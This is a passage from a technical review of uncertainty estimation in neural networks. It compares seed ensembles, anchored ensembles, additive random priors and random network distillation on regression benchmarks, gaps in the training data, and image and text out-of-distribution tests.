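| Boston | 0.08 | 2.41 ± 0.25 | 2.52 ± 0.05 | 2.70 |
| Protein | 0.5 | 2.83 ± 0.02 | 2.89 ± 0.01 | 2.94 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 0.94 ± 0.12 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Song | 0.7 | 3.35 | 3.60 | 3.59 |

Anchored ensembles did better on the three data sets with almost no noise. On Yacht, the difference of 0.81 means the anchored ensemble assigned about 2.2 times as much probability density to the true outcomes, on geometric average. The seed ensemble scored better on six of the other seven data sets, but only its leads on Kin8nm, Protein and Song look clear, and the Song result comes from a single run. On the seventh, Concrete, the anchored ensemble scored slightly better, by less than the standard error.

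These scores are weak evidence of how the ensembles behave in regions without data, because each test set was a random 10% of the same data and most test points had similar training points nearby. Each member of the seed ensemble predicted its own noise level for every input, whereas the anchored ensemble used one constant noise level for the whole data set. This difference may explain some of the seed ensemble's advantage on noisier data.

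The single network's results, in the last column, raise a bigger problem. A single network has no disagreement between members, and this one predicted the same variance for every input. Yet it beat the seed ensemble on Energy and Naval, two of the three data sets where anchors seemed to help most, and it also beat the anchored ensemble on Energy. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that this calls the benchmark's validity into question. The anchored ensemble clearly beat both of the others only on Naval and Yacht.

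The anchored ensemble's weak result on Energy may be partly due to its small size. With the noise variance set to almost zero, nearly all the predicted variance comes from disagreement between the networks, so the penalty is very large wherever all five happen to agree on a wrong answer. Going from five networks to ten improved the score on Energy from 0.96 to 0.52, and on Yacht from 0.37 to 0.18.

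### Tests outside the training range

In *Toward Robust Uncertainty Estimation with Random Activation Functions*, Stoyanova, Ghandi and Tavakol (2023) compared seed ensembles with several prior-based methods on inputs beyond the training data. These methods included anchored ensembles, additive priors with bootstrapping, and the matched random functions that He and colleagues derived from very wide networks. The paper's own method is an anchored ensemble in which each member uses a different activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. Every ensemble had five members, each with one hidden layer of 100 units.

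The 20 synthetic problems have one to ten inputs, and their test inputs are drawn from wider ranges than the training inputs. Five more problems use real data sets, with some input features hidden to increase the noise. The table shows the negative log-likelihood on eight of the 25 problems. The last two rows are real data sets.

| Problem | Seed ensemble | Anchored ensemble | Additive priors | Random activation functions |
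|---|---|---|---|---|
| He et al., 1 input | over 100 | 38.75 | 13.05 | 2.21 |
| Forrester et al., 1 input | over 100 | 50.82 | 13.70 | 0.64 |
| Friedman, 5 inputs | 96.94 | 15.04 | 4.22 | 1.78 |
| Piston simulation, 7 inputs | −2.19 | 3.50 | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| Robot arm, 8 inputs | 10.71 | 7.11 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Wing weight, 10 inputs | over 100 | 5.46 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Naval propulsion | −2.27 | 3.92 | 2.16 | 1.91 |
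| Parkinson's disease | 26.74 | over 100 | over 100 | 45.69 |

Across the 20 synthetic problems, additive priors scored better than the seed ensemble on 17 and worse on two. On the remaining problem, both scored above 100, and the published table does not distinguish between scores that high. Anchored ensembles beat the seed ensemble on 14 problems and lost on five. The matched random functions of He and colleagues won on 14 and lost on two, with four undecided. On the five real data sets, additive priors won on only two.

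These counts do not account for the published confidence intervals, which are identical for the likelihood and the root mean squared error on almost every data set. The two scores have different scales, so at least one set of intervals is probably wrong. Some of the narrower wins may therefore be due to chance.

The first row comes from a problem where the true function is x sin(x) and the training data form two clusters with a gap between them. In the plots, the uncertainty bands of the seed and anchored ensembles stayed narrow where there were no data, while those of the additive priors and the matched random functions widened. The additive priors were still badly overconfident. If we ignore the logarithmic term in the likelihood, a score of 13 corresponds to a typical miss of about five predicted standard deviations, and a score of 39 to about nine.

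On the two one-input problems, the additive priors had better likelihoods than the seed ensemble but larger root mean squared errors (5.24 and 5.70, compared with 3.71 and 5.00). Their advantage in likelihood came entirely from predicting a larger variance.

The anchored result is weaker than Pearce's toy plots suggest. This may be because Stoyanova and colleagues pulled each member's weights towards its own starting weights, whereas Pearce and colleagues got better results by drawing the anchors separately. The data and network sizes also differed.

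The prior methods did much worse than the seed ensemble on problems they failed to fit at all. On Naval propulsion, the root mean squared error was 0.02 for the seed ensemble, 9.40 for additive priors and 38.86 for anchors. The piston simulation shows the same pattern. A prior far too large for the targets could cause this, although Stoyanova and colleagues don't identify the cause.

Changing the activation functions often helped more than adding a random function. Different activation functions make members extrapolate differently even when they fit the training data equally well. Stoyanova and colleagues' method had or tied for the best score on most of the synthetic problems. When they also gave the members of an additive-prior ensemble different activation functions, its score on the Parkinson's data improved from over 100 to 48.66. On two larger data sets, about superconductors and the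 popularity of news articles, their method scored 5.49 and 25.89, while additive priors scored over 100 on both.

### Gaps in real data and the shape of the prior

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, created gaps in eight UCI data sets. They sorted the points by one input feature, removed the middle third from training, and repeated this for ten splits. They then measured how well disagreement separated familiar test points from the removed points on which the model's error was larger than on 90% of the familiar ones.

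Their setup isolates the contribution of the prior. For each member, a trainable network learns to cancel a fixed random function at the training inputs, without seeing the targets. Members disagree elsewhere because part of the random function remains there. A separate network makes the prediction. In an ordinary ensemble with additive priors, by contrast, each member also fits the targets. The baseline was a ten-member bootstrapped ensemble rather than one whose members differ only in their random seeds.

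For the random function, they tried a ReLU network, which is the usual choice, and a sum of 1,024 cosine waves with random frequencies and phases, which they call a randomized Fourier network. The Fourier network's length scale sets how far apart two inputs must be before the function's values become nearly unrelated, so a shorter length scale gives a more wiggly function.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean correlation between uncertainty and error |
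|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| ReLU prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Fourier prior, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Fourier prior, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The ReLU prior was barely better than bootstrapping at detecting the gaps, with a higher AUROC on four data sets and a lower one on the other four. The Fourier prior with length scale 0.25 beat bootstrapping on seven of the eight. Its largest gain was on Power, where the AUROC rose from 0.557, little better than chance, to 0.907. A length scale of 0.25 was the shortest of the five tested, so a shorter one might do better.

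Bootstrapping was best at predicting the size of the errors, perhaps partly because of the setup. The members of the bootstrapped ensemble are trained on the targets, so their predictions can differ more where the targets are hard to fit. The prior functions are not trained on the targets, and how much they differ depends only on where the training inputs lie. An engineer might prefer the Fourier prior for detecting when a model has left its training range, and bootstrapping for ranking predictions by likely error.

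A synthetic example shows why the shape of the prior matters. Diaz-Bone and colleagues drew a smooth random function on the interval from 0 to 10 and placed 150 training points in three tight clusters. Both the bootstrapped ensemble and the ReLU prior gave confident but wrong predictions between the clusters. The random ReLU functions were almost straight lines over this interval, and a trained network can cancel a straight line across a gap by fitting it at the two ends, as in the earlier example with the prior 3x. The Fourier functions keep bending between the clusters, so the network can't cancel them this way.

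Even so, the ReLU prior's AUROC on this task was 0.995, close to the Fourier prior's 0.997. AUROC can be high even when there is very little disagreement in the gap, as long as there is even less at the training points. The correlation with error differed more, at 0.393 for the ReLU prior and 0.681 for the Fourier prior with length scale 0.5. But the task favours the Fourier prior, which approximates the family of smooth functions that generated the data.

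These results seem to conflict with those of Stoyanova and colleagues, who found that uncertainty did widen in the gap with additive priors. A ReLU network bends only where one of its units switches on or off. A random ReLU function can therefore bend usefully in one gap but be nearly straight across another, depending on the range of the inputs and the network's random weights. The two experiments also trained their priors differently.

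### Surrogate models in science and engineering

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow scientific calculation. If users know when an input is outside the model's training range, they can run the original calculation instead. Much recent work still relies on seed ensembles. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) uses five-member seed ensembles and proposes returning to the numerical solver when the members disagree.

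*Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) also uses five seeds, to predict how quickly the plasma in a fusion device drifts out of position. When the researchers divided the test cases into four groups, from least to most disagreement, the average error rose from each group to the next. To allow for the small ensemble, they used Student's t-distribution, which makes a 95% interval about 1.4 times as wide as a normal distribution would. This correction would help little if all five networks made the same mistake.

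*A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), which is about choosing which data to label next, combines additive priors with bootstrapping. It uses 100 networks, each with two hidden layers of 50 units. It describes the combination as crucial for improving on plain ensembles, but this claim does not separate the effect of the priors from that of bootstrapping.

In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) show in detail how a seed ensemble behaves in a large region without data. A turbulence closure is a formula that estimates the effect of turbulence in a fluid simulation. They trained networks to reproduce a known closure with two inputs and three outputs. The closure's form depends on the sign of an intermediate quantity, D, so they trained once on inputs where D ≥ 0 and once where D ≤ 0.

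They compared 40 seed networks with two Gaussian processes and two approximate Bayesian methods for neural networks. The Bayesian methods were Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time, and variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the weights.

| Method | Root mean squared error, trained on D ≥ 0 | Negative log-likelihood (millions), trained on D ≥ 0 | Root mean squared error, trained on D ≤ 0 | Negative log-likelihood (millions), trained on D ≤ 0 |
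|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed ensemble | 0.038 | −5.9 | 0.041 | −5.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 1,174 | 0.059 | 22,610 |
| Variational inference | 0.028 | −2.8 | 0.082 | −2.0 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.018 | −3.6 | 0.028 | −4.4 |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.021 | −4.1 | 0.059 | 8.8 |

The likelihoods are large because they are evidently totals over a test grid of 490,000 points. The seed ensemble had the best likelihood in both cases, although the exact Gaussian process made more accurate predictions. The scores appear to cover the whole grid, including the part used for training, so an ensemble could raise its score a lot with very precise predictions on familiar inputs and still do poorly on unfamiliar ones.

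When the models were trained on D ≤ 0, the largest errors were not at the points furthest from the data. The seed ensemble's disagreement matched this pattern better than the other methods' uncertainty, which mostly grew with distance. But the ensemble was overconfident at the edge of the training data, and when trained on D ≥ 0, it was overconfident in the unfamiliar region more generally. Its error was also roughly 80 to 90 times as large as when it was trained on the full range of inputs.

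Grogan and colleagues conclude that the seed ensemble was the best method overall for estimating epistemic uncertainty, ahead of dropout and variational inference. They mention anchored ensembles as a remedy for members that become too similar, but they did not test anchors or additive priors, so their results do not show whether a prior would have reduced the ensemble's overconfidence.

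## Unfamiliar images, text and shifted data

An image has hundreds or thousands of input values, so researchers can't plot an ensemble's predictions over the whole input space as they can when there is only one. Instead, they train a classifier on some kinds of image or text, test it on other kinds, and count how often it makes high-confidence predictions. Pearce and colleagues published such tests of anchored ensembles in 2020. That year, He and colleagues also tested their matched random functions on images and on flight data that shifted over time.

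### Clothing, digits and noise

Pearce and colleagues used Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. They removed sneakers and trousers and trained ensembles on 48,000 pictures from the other eight classes. Each ensemble had five networks, each with three layers of 100 units. As in their toy regression problem, the ensembles differed only in the penalty on the weights: none (a seed ensemble), ordinary weight decay, or anchors.

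The table shows the mean share, over five runs, of pictures for which the averaged prediction gave one class a probability of at least 90%. A lower share is better for unfamiliar pictures.

| Test pictures | Single network, weight decay | Five networks, no penalty | Five networks, weight decay | Five networks, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar clothing | 0.660 | 0.733 | 0.634 | 0.631 |
| Sneakers and trousers | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.429 | 0.452 |
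| Rotated, flipped or inverted clothing | 0.429 | 0.364 | 0.342 | 0.246 |
| MNIST digits | 0.160 | 0.104 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.143 | 0.301 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Random noise | 0.364 | 0.045 | 0.143 | 0.006 |

The three ensembles had similar accuracy on familiar clothing, between 87.8% and 89.0%. Compared with weight decay, anchors cut the share of confident predictions by 96% on noise and by 43% on digits. On the unfamiliar clothing, sneakers and trousers, the share was 5% higher with anchors. Anchors therefore helped more as the pictures became less like the training data.

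The small difference on unfamiliar clothing is probably due to chance. For sneakers alone, the shares were 0.589 with weight decay and 0.578 with anchors, with standard errors of about 0.05. For trousers, they were 0.269 and 0.325, with standard errors of 0.020 and 0.037.

The seed ensemble was more confident than the anchored ensemble by 0.129 on unfamiliar clothing, where lower confidence is better. But it was also more confident by 0.102 on familiar clothing, so much of its excess confidence was not specific to unfamiliar pictures.

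If a system used the anchored ensemble and sent every prediction with less than 90% confidence to a human, it would send 37% of the familiar clothing for review. It would still accept an answer for 45% of the sneakers and trousers, and all of those answers would be wrong.

Extrapolation parameters, the weights that the training data leave free, are a likely reason for this pattern. Noise fills the whole image, including pixels near the edge that are blank in most training examples, so it reveals the differences between ensemble members that anchors preserve there. A sneaker covers much the same pixels as the sandals and ankle boots in the training set, so the members have already learned similar responses to those pixels.

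### Low confidence without disagreement

An averaged prediction can lack confidence even when all the members agree, as with the blurred photograph of a cat or dog. Pearce and colleagues scored only the averaged prediction, so their results don't show how much the members disagreed.

Disagreement between ensemble members can't fully explain low confidence in these tests, because a single network can also have low confidence. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, weight decay reduced confidence more than averaging five networks did. The single network with weight decay was confident on only 14.3% of the photographs, compared with 30.1% for the seed ensemble of five.

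The size of the benefit also depends on the measure. Besides the 90% threshold, Pearce and colleagues measured the entropy of the averaged prediction, which ranges from 0 to 2.08 with eight classes. The two measures correlated strongly overall but differed on the photographs, where anchors cut the confident share from 0.115 to 0.065 while entropy hardly changed (1.239 with weight decay and 1.251 with anchors). Anchors removed some of the most confident predictions there without making the typical prediction less certain. On Gaussian noise, anchors improved both measures, raising entropy from 1.048 to 1.238.

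### Film reviews and meaningless text

For text, Pearce and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 25,000 IMDb film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They then gave the networks Reuters news stories and three kinds of meaningless text: one random word repeated, a string of random words, and a string of words drawn only from the 100 rarest in a 6,000-word vocabulary. The table again shows the share of predictions at or above 90%, averaged over five runs.

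| Test text | Single network, weight decay | Five networks, no penalty | Five networks, weight decay | Five networks, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.637 | 0.670 | 0.612 | 0.603 |
| News stories | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| One word repeated | 0.153 | 0.141 | 0.091 | 0.075 |
| Random words | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.061 |
| Random rare words | 0.326 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.009 |

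On news stories, the only realistic text in the test, anchors were no better than weight decay, and both had about half the seed ensemble's share of confident predictions. On film reviews, the seed ensemble was the most accurate at 89.1%, compared with 87.7% for anchors and 87.1% for weight decay.

Anchors helped most on rare words, where the share fell from 0.055 to 0.009. The network represents each word as a list of trainable numbers, which training rarely updates for rare words. Anchors may therefore keep those numbers different across members, as with the blank pixels, although Pearce and colleagues did not test this explanation.

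### Colour photographs

The largest networks in these tests had about 8.7 million weights and a design similar to VGG-13, an image network from 2014. Pearce and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but left out the ship and dog classes. They again used five networks per ensemble, and added an anchored ensemble of ten. The shares are averages over three runs.

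| Test pictures | Single network, weight decay | Five, no penalty | Five, weight decay | Five, anchors | Ten, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 0.671 | 0.607 | 0.594 | 0.567 | 0.549 |
| Ships and dogs | 0.466 | 0.330 | 0.296 | 0.258 | 0.256 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.440 | 0.208 | 0.219 | 0.184 | 0.119 |
| MNIST digits | 0.540 | 0.275 | 0.188 | 0.149 | 0.145 |
| Scrambled photographs | 0.459 | 0.175 | 0.106 | 0.134 | 0.122 |
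| Inverted photographs | 0.324 | 0.209 | 0.153 | 0.136 | 0.124 |
| Noise | 0.948 | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.118 | 0.161 |

The largest difference by far was again on noise pictures, which had a few random pixels set to a very large value that no camera would produce. On scrambled photographs, weight decay did better than anchors. On ships and dogs, anchors lowered the share by 0.038 compared with weight decay, but they also lowered it by 0.027 on familiar photographs, so most of that gain came from a general loss of confidence.

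With only three runs per method, a gap of a few hundredths between two ensembles may be chance. For example, doubling the anchored ensemble from five networks to ten raised its share on noise from 0.118 to 0.161, but there is no obvious reason why more networks should make an ensemble more confident on noise.

The anchored networks also trained for 25 passes through the data, those with weight decay for 30, and those with no penalty for 15. Pearce and colleagues chose these numbers to roughly match the methods' accuracy and their confidence on the training data. This makes the comparison of confidence on unfamiliar pictures fairer, but the results reflect both the penalty and the length of training.

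### A random function matched to the network

He et al. build each member's fixed random function from its starting weights and a second random draw of weights, with the last layer of the second draw set to zero. The function's value at an input is how fast the starting network's output for that input changes as its weights move in the direction of the second draw.

A tiny network computes v·w·x, where w is the hidden weight and v is the last weight. If it starts at w = 0.5 and v = 2, its initial output is x. A second random draw gives −0.3 for the hidden weight, and the draw's value for the last weight is set to zero. Changing w changes the output at a rate of 2x, so the random function is −0.3 × 2x = −0.6x. Adding this to the initial output means the ensemble member starts at 0.4x. Training can change v and w, but the −0.6x term stays fixed.

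The last layer is set to zero in the second draw because the randomness of the starting function already matches that layer's contribution to training, so only the hidden layers' contribution is missing. Besides comparing their method with seed ensembles, He and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks and very large ensembles, their ensemble is never more confident than one with the earlier random priors when the model includes outcome noise.

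They tested two versions, one that pulls each member's weights towards their starting values and one that pulls them towards zero, as the additive rule does. The theory fits the first version better because it describes only networks whose weights stay close to where they started. The comparison included seed ensembles, additive priors and anchored ensembles. The anchored networks used their starting weights as anchors, which Pearce and colleagues had found less effective than drawing the anchors separately. The comparison may therefore understate how well anchoring works.

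The conference's summary of the reviews of He and colleagues' paper lists heavy computation as a drawback. He and colleagues call the extra computation in training negligible, because a program can calculate the random function once for each training input and store the result. For a new input, that calculation takes about as much computation as three ordinary passes through the network, and each ensemble member must store three sets of weights instead of one.

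### Flights later in the year

To test the method under a real shift, He and colleagues used a data set of flight delays from 2008, in date order. They trained ensembles of five networks on the first 700,000 flights and tested them on five later blocks of 100,000 flights. The first block started right after the training data, and the last started at flight five million.

The matched functions had slightly worse negative log-likelihoods than the seed ensemble on the block closest to the training data, but better ones on later blocks, and their scores worsened less as the shift grew. However, the ensembles did better on the block at four million than on the earlier one at three million, which He and colleagues attribute to a seasonal effect.

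He and colleagues also pooled all 500,000 test flights and looked only at predictions above a given level of confidence. At every level, the matched functions had a lower root mean squared error than the other ensembles, and the gap was widest among the most confident predictions. They show these results only as curves, so it is hard to say how large the benefit was. The results are better evidence about practical use than tests on random noise, because the later flights are real data with known outcomes.

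### Letters and house numbers

For images, He and colleagues treated classification as regression, training the network to output a high number for the correct class and zero for the others. They then divided all outputs by a single number and applied softmax. They chose that number using held-out familiar images, so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible.

Each ensemble had ten small networks trained on the MNIST digits. The test set mixed digits with images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. The score was the error rate among predictions above a confidence threshold, with every letter counted as an error. For example, if 900 digits and 300 letters pass the threshold and 10 of the digits are misclassified, the error rate is 310 out of 1,200, or 26%. An ensemble can lower this rate by being less confident on letters.

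At a threshold of 0.6, the matched functions had an error rate more than 15% lower than that of any other ensemble, including those with additive priors and anchors, but their error on ordinary digits was about 0.2 percentage points higher. On these simple images, the ensembles' results were also close to an exact calculation for infinitely wide networks, even though the ensembles' networks had only 200 units per layer.

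The benefit disappeared on harder images. He et al. trained ten-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The matched functions and the additive priors had the lowest error on familiar images. On the mixture, the methods did not clearly differ.

This result depends on how the targets are scaled. The random function is never trained, so its effect depends on its size relative to the network's target outputs. If the target for the correct class is 10 instead of 1, the same random function is ten times smaller relative to the target. He and colleagues chose the target size separately for each method, based on accuracy on familiar images. When they used one size for all methods, the outcome reversed, and the matched functions did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 itself but better than the others on the mixture.

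The second comparison isn't clearly fairer than the first. The common size came from the matched functions' starting outputs, which are larger than those of a plain network. Larger targets tend to make predictions more confident, so the common size may have made the seed ensemble overconfident. However, choosing the size by accuracy on familiar images doesn't account for caution on unfamiliar ones. He and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which more cautious settings do better on unfamiliar images and worse on familiar ones.

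### Later image tests

Few tests from 2025 and 2026 appear to isolate an additive or anchored prior on images with a modern network. The clearest recent comparison of prior functions, by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, used tables of numbers. There are CIFAR-10 results for copying error and joint predictions, but they address different questions.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) comes closer. Its baselines include deep ensembles and epistemic neural networks, and its image tests include CIFAR-10 against SVHN and ImageNet against ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to be unfamiliar to ImageNet classifiers. One common type of epistemic neural network is the epinet, a small network that adds random variation to the output of a large one. As *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) explains, an epinet contains a fixed random prior network alongside its trainable part. But an epinet also replaces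 several full networks with one, so a difference between its score and a deep ensemble's could come from the random prior or from using a single full network.

Research on the neural tangent kernel has also moved away from ensembles. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) trains a single network of about five million weights on CIFAR-10, then calculates uncertainty from that network's features. It uses SVHN and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar data. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) tests residual networks, a standard modern design. Its title could mislead, because its anchors are not random draws of weights.

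Seed ensembles, by contrast, have many results at this scale. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) combined up to eight residual networks on CIFAR-10 and up to four networks on ImageNet, and found that both ensembles significantly improved out-of-distribution detection. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared methods on CIFAR-10 using a score based on log-probability. The deep ensemble did best on familiar images and, in all but one scenario, on out-of-distribution images.

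Ensemble designs that use fewer resources have not always kept this advantage. In BatchEnsemble, the members share one network and differ only by small adjustments. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and worse than a deep ensemble. On MNIST, its members computed almost the same function. A random prior might make such members differ more, but the paper's experiments did not test this.

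### Does more disagreement help on large images?

Random priors are meant to help by increasing disagreement between ensemble members on unfamiliar inputs. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that, for convolutional networks of the size used on ImageNet, disagreement was not a useful sign that an image was unfamiliar. Ensembles still detected unfamiliar images better than single networks did. The paper's explanation is that members make different mistakes when separating familiar from unfamiliar images, and combining the members cancels some of these mistakes.

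If that explanation is right, a random prior could increase disagreement without improving detection. But the finding concerns disagreement between networks trained from different random seeds, which isn't designed to be low near the data and high elsewhere. A well-chosen prior might produce more useful disagreement, as the wiggly prior functions did in the gaps of tabular data. Settling this would require adding priors to large image networks and testing how well the disagreement itself detects unfamiliar inputs.

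Other researchers have tried to increase disagreement without a random prior. In *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) reverse weight decay. Each network trains normally, but whenever its loss is below a threshold, training also pushes its weights to grow. Weights that matter for the training data can't grow much without raising the loss, so most of the growth is in the others.

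For linear models, de Mathelin and colleagues derive how much each weight varies between members:

variance of weight k = max(c / s_k² − θ_k², 0)

Here s_k² is the average square of feature k in the training data, θ_k is the true value of its weight, and c depends on how much training error the user tolerates. Suppose c is 0.01 and there are two features, both with a true weight of zero. The first has s² = 1, so its weight has a variance of 0.01. The second has s² = 0.0001, so its weight has a variance of 100. On typical training inputs, each feature adds 0.01 to the variance of the prediction. If the second feature, normally close to zero, takes the value 1 in an unfamiliar input, it adds 100.

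Anti-regularised ensembles, like anchored ones, let members differ where the data don't constrain the weights, but the tolerated training error, rather than the prior, sets the size of the differences. De Mathelin and colleagues report significantly better uncertainty estimates outside the training data than recent deep ensembles, in both regression and classification. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) uses a similar idea, rewarding a wide spread of weights as long as the model still fits the data, and also reports better out-of-distribution detection. Both results suggest that seed ensembles can be improved, but not that a random prior is the best way to do it.

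### Gaps in the evidence

Few of these results cover the cases where a detector would be most useful. Anchors had their largest effect on noise and meaningless text, which simpler checks could probably catch. When the unfamiliar inputs were classes from the same data set, anchors did no better than weight decay on clothing images and only slightly better on photographs. It is unclear whether a stronger or differently shaped prior would help with unfamiliar classes.

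Modern image networks also differ in design from the small networks in the regression tests. They usually contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Doubling all the weights just before such a layer leaves the output almost unchanged, so the size of an anchor for those weights has little effect on the function it represents. An additive prior avoids this problem because a designer can set the size of its output directly. But a large trained network may be better than those small ones at cancelling the prior on unfamiliar images.

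Many current systems also start from a network pretrained on a large collection of images or text. If all ensemble members start with the same pretrained weights, different seeds affect only the new layers and the order of the data, which could leave the members much more alike. A random prior might matter more there than in the tests above, which all used networks trained from scratch. The text results are the most dated because they come from a small convolutional network with a 6,000-word vocabulary rather than a transformer, the design behind current language models.

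## Networks trained to copy random networks

The ensembles described so far estimate uncertainty by comparing several networks' outputs on the same input. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, by Kamil Ciosek and colleagues, keeps the fixed random functions of additive priors but uses them as targets for other networks to copy. The uncertainty at an input is the copying error, which is how far a trained network's output is from the random network's output there.

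The method has three steps:

1. Draw a network with random weights and leave those weights fixed. This network takes the same inputs as the real task, such as photographs, and outputs a list of meaningless numbers.
2. Train a second network to output the same numbers on the training inputs.
3. At a new input, run both networks and average the squared differences between their outputs.

If the random network g and the copying network u each have K outputs, the score at an input x is

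(1/K) Σₖ (uₖ(x) − gₖ(x))²

Suppose each network has K = 2 outputs. On a familiar photograph, the random network outputs (0.8, −0.3) and the copying network outputs (0.7, −0.1), so the score is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025. On an unfamiliar photograph, they output (1.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.9), so the score is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

None of these steps uses the labels, so changing the labels on all the training photographs from "dog" and "frog" to "indoors" and "outdoors" would leave every copying error the same. The method therefore needs a separate classifier to make predictions, and it can't show that a familiar kind of image is hard to classify.

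The score can also be computed from just one random network and one copy, because it doesn't measure disagreement between ensemble members. Averaging over ten pairs, each with its own random network, makes the result less dependent on any single draw. Ciosek and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these scores never understate the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm.

### Random network distillation

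*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) had used the same procedure two years earlier to make reinforcement learning agents explore. It gave agents the copying error as an extra reward, so that they would seek out situations unlike those they had already encountered.

Earlier exploration methods often rewarded agents for errors in predicting what would happen next. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because the next picture is always unpredictable. Having the agent predict the output of a fixed random network avoids this problem, because the current input fully determines that output.

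Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the target, a model that cannot represent the target, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first indicates that an input is unfamiliar. Copying a random network removes the randomness in the target, and a flexible enough copying network can represent the target. Training can still fail to find the best fit, so the copying error can be high on a familiar input if training stopped too early.

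Copying error would not identify unfamiliar inputs if the trained network copied the random one perfectly, because the error would be zero even far from the data. Burda and colleagues tested for this on MNIST by training copying networks on mixtures of zeros and one other digit. They varied the number of examples of the other digit while keeping the total fixed. The error on new images of that digit fell as its number of training examples rose, so training had not produced a copy that worked equally well everywhere. The test did not compare copying error with an ensemble.

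The inputs also need to be scaled well, because the random network's weights are fixed and can't adapt to the data. If the inputs are badly scaled, the network's outputs may hardly vary and be easy to copy on every input. Burda and colleagues subtract the mean from each input value, divide by the standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. Clipping can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, because a value 6 standard deviations above the mean becomes identical to one 60 above it.

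Burda and colleagues also point out a close link to additive priors. If every target in the additive rule is zero, the trained network has to learn the negative of the fixed random function, and the sum of the two is the copying error, apart from its sign. Each output of a copying network therefore acts like one member of an additive-prior ensemble trained only on zero targets.

Because of this link, copying error can fail in the same way as an additive prior. In the earlier example with the random function 3x, a copying network that continued in a straight line would have no error at x = 10, even though the data ended at x = 2.

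### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Ciosek and colleagues trained networks on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They then measured how well each method separated familiar images from images of the withheld classes and from SVHN photographs of house numbers. All the methods were based on the same residual network design.

Some of the ensembles also used adversarial training, which adds training images with small changes chosen to increase the network's error. This step is optional in the original deep ensemble method. The table gives the AUROC.

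| Method | Number of networks | Withheld classes | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying error | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Plain classifier | 1 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Copying error | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Seed ensemble | 10 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With one network, the plain classifier misordered about 18% of the familiar–unfamiliar pairs on withheld classes, and the copying error misordered almost none. With ten networks, the ensemble's share fell to 7%, but the copying error's share, which was already near zero, hardly changed.

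Adversarial training removed most of the remaining difference between the ensemble and copying error. With it, the ensemble was slightly worse on withheld classes and slightly better on house numbers. Ciosek and colleagues say the two methods performed about the same with ten networks, after allowing for statistical error.

The abstract's claim that random priors "outperform deep ensembles in practice" holds against the plain ensemble in the table but not against the ensemble of ten with adversarial training. The term "random priors" could also mislead, because here it refers to copying error and not to the additive priors of Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer. The experiment didn't test whether adding random functions to an ensemble's predictions improves its disagreement.

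The near-perfect score on withheld classes is surprising because the withheld images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, and the copying network was trained without labels that would make class boundaries matter. House numbers, which look much less like the training images, were harder to detect. These results would be easier to explain if the familiar test images had also been in the training set, since training directly reduces the copying error on those images, whatever they depict.

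### Training on 75 images

Training on the full data did not bring the copying error close to zero, even on the training images. Ciosek and colleagues used the same network design and training settings for all methods, and the copying networks did not fully converge under them. Incomplete convergence is the fourth cause of error listed by Burda and colleagues.

Ciosek and colleagues repeated the comparison with only 75 training images to see how the method performs when the copy is nearly exact. Copying error then outperformed the other methods by a clear margin. They acknowledge that such a small training set isn't practical for real tasks, and present the result as evidence of what the method could do if trained to convergence.

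However, using fewer images affects the baseline classifier as well as convergence. A classifier trained on 75 photographs will make many mistakes on new photographs of the same classes, so its confidence is a poor guide to which images are familiar. Copying error doesn't depend on learning the classes, so the wider gap may come from a weaker baseline as well as a better copy. Training the copying networks for longer on the full data would separate the two explanations.

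### Confidence was the baseline, not disagreement

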